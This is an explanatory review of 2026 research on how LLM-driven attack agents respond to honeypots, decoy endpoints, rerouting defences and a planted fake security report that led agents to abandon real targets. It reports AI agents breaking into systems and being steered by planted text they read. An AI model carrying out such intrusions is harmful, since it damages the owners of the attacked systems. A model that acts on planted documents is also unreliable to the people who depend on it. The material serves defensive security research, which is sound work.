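*Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, summarises a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton in which recognising a trap did little to stop language models from attacking it. They showed 21 models 174 file listings, web server logs and similar items, and asked which lines the models would attack and which looked like traps. The models chose to attack 78.5% of the traps, compared with 37% for 47 people in an earlier study. When a model identified a trap in its reasoning, it still attacked that trap 73% of the time. Models that recognised more traps were no better at avoiding them.

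The white paper treats this as a gap between recognition and action, but a simpler explanation is that the attacker had nothing to lose by attacking a decoy. L is then zero and the attack threshold, G/(G + L), is 100%, so the attacker should attack anything it isn't certain is a decoy. Marking a line on a questionnaire uses up no budget and carries no risk of being caught. The people in the earlier study faced no real consequences either, but they may have answered as if they did.

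If marking a trap had little downside for the models, that would also explain why the traps didn't protect the real weaknesses. In the earlier study, decoys drew people away from real weaknesses, but Prinos and colleagues found no significant effect on the models, which could mark both the traps and the real weaknesses.

hrbrmstr notes that these results conflict with Tracebit's repeat of the Tularosa study, where information about decoys did change the outcome. One possible reason is that an agent in a live attack has limited time, so following a decoy costs it something. The questionnaire also had no unwarned group, since it asked every model to look for traps.

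### Attacking on a budget

*LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker such a cost. The agent has between $1 and $5 to spend on running its language model, and 20 apparently vulnerable hosts to choose from. Eight are honeypots, but the agent isn't told which ones. It has a suspicion score for each host, which it updates after getting into that host. It repeatedly decides whether to continue with a host or skip it and spend the money on others.

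The rule for choosing a host has the same form as the attack threshold. G is the value of the host if it is real, and L is the money the agent expects to waste if it is a honeypot. Wasted money is the only harm a honeypot does the agent in this setting so, strictly speaking, L should depend on what else the money could buy. An agent with plenty of money and few other targets can afford to explore a suspicious host, while one with many promising alternatives should give up on it sooner. Xie and colleagues use a fixed value for L and separately lower a host's priority as the agent spends money on it.

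The suspicion score takes the place of the posterior, but Xie and colleagues say it isn't a calibrated probability. It measures how much a host resembles known honeypots and doesn't include a prior. The agent would be as suspicious of a host on a network with 1% honeypots as on one with 40%, whereas a Bayesian would be much less suspicious of it on the network with 1%.

With $1 or $2 to spend, the agent broke into no more real hosts than when it chose at random. With $3 or more, it broke into more real hosts than when it chose at random or divided the money equally. The evidence is limited, with three runs for each budget, and the laboratory setup made honeypots unusually easy to tell from real hosts once the agent was inside.

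### Defences tested in late 2026

In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) added a decoy endpoint, an address with no legitimate use, to a web application with a real vulnerability. The decoy adapts its answers to what the attacker does. They tested eight attack agents, each with two models and three runs per model. Successful attacks on the real vulnerability fell from 46 of 48 runs (95.8%) to 38 (79.2%).

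The decoy hardly affected most of the agents. Five of the eight prevented attacks came from two agents that ran the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Among the other agents, successes fell only from 35 of 36 to 33. The real vulnerability remained reachable throughout, as in Ghifiardi's first test, so an agent could try the decoy and then attack the real target. In nine of the 48 runs, the decoy also got the agent to hand over a key from the attacker's own machine, which could help a defender even when the attack succeeds.

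Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, tested a defence that doesn't rely on the attacker continuing to prefer the bait. When a client touches a decoy or sends certain kinds of malicious request, a router sends everything it does afterwards to an isolated copy of the application. The table counts the tasks on which the attacker compromised the real application:

| Attacker | Tasks | No defence | With decoys and rerouting |
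|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 used to develop the defence | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | the same 40 | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) |
| ARTEX, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 |

ARTEX is an attack framework that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions. Its exploits succeeded against the copy of the application, rather than the real one, in 14 of the 40 tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. The attacker's beliefs about decoys matter less here, because it can't get back to the real application by becoming suspicious later.

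Roh and colleagues didn't compare this defence with one that blocks the same clients. Blocking might have protected the real application equally well, as removing the leak did in Ghifiardi's study, but it wouldn't have misled the attacker. Across two versions of the defence, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, and in five of those reports it called something else a decoy. Every attacker, with or without the defence, was told to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, and none knew whether decoys were present. The results therefore show how decoys affect a wary agent, without isolating the effect of its wariness.

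Decoys can also change what the defender believes. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services that draw out differences in how models behave. They could identify which of 15 models was behind an attack, with about 90% accuracy, from the attacker's interactions with one of these services. In the game models' terms, the defender is learning the attacker's type.

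Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) is the most direct test of how information about decoys affects attackers. Agents had two hours to attack a cloud account that contained ordinary decoys. In some runs, Tracebit also planted a fake security report describing the real targets as decoys. For four of the seven models tested, agents achieved at least one of their objectives in 39 of 40 runs without the report and 2 of 40 with it. Some agents believed the report and stopped early.

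This resembles the fake honeypots that Rowe and his co-authors proposed in 2007, except that the defender changes only what the attacker reads about the machines. It also contradicts Pawlick and Zhu's signalling game, which predicts that a rational attacker ignores labels the defender can falsify without penalty. The agents apparently didn't consider that the defender might have written the report.

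Tracebit highlights the four models for which the report worked so well. When it combined the report with eight other deceptive techniques, those models reached no objective in 40 runs, while the other three still reached one in 13 of 30. Astra, one of those three, succeeded in eight of its ten runs. Tracebit has found more capable models harder to deceive, and expects its research to end up in the training data of new models. An agent that learned to expect such reports whether or not the targets were real would have no reason to change its beliefs about the targets when it found one.
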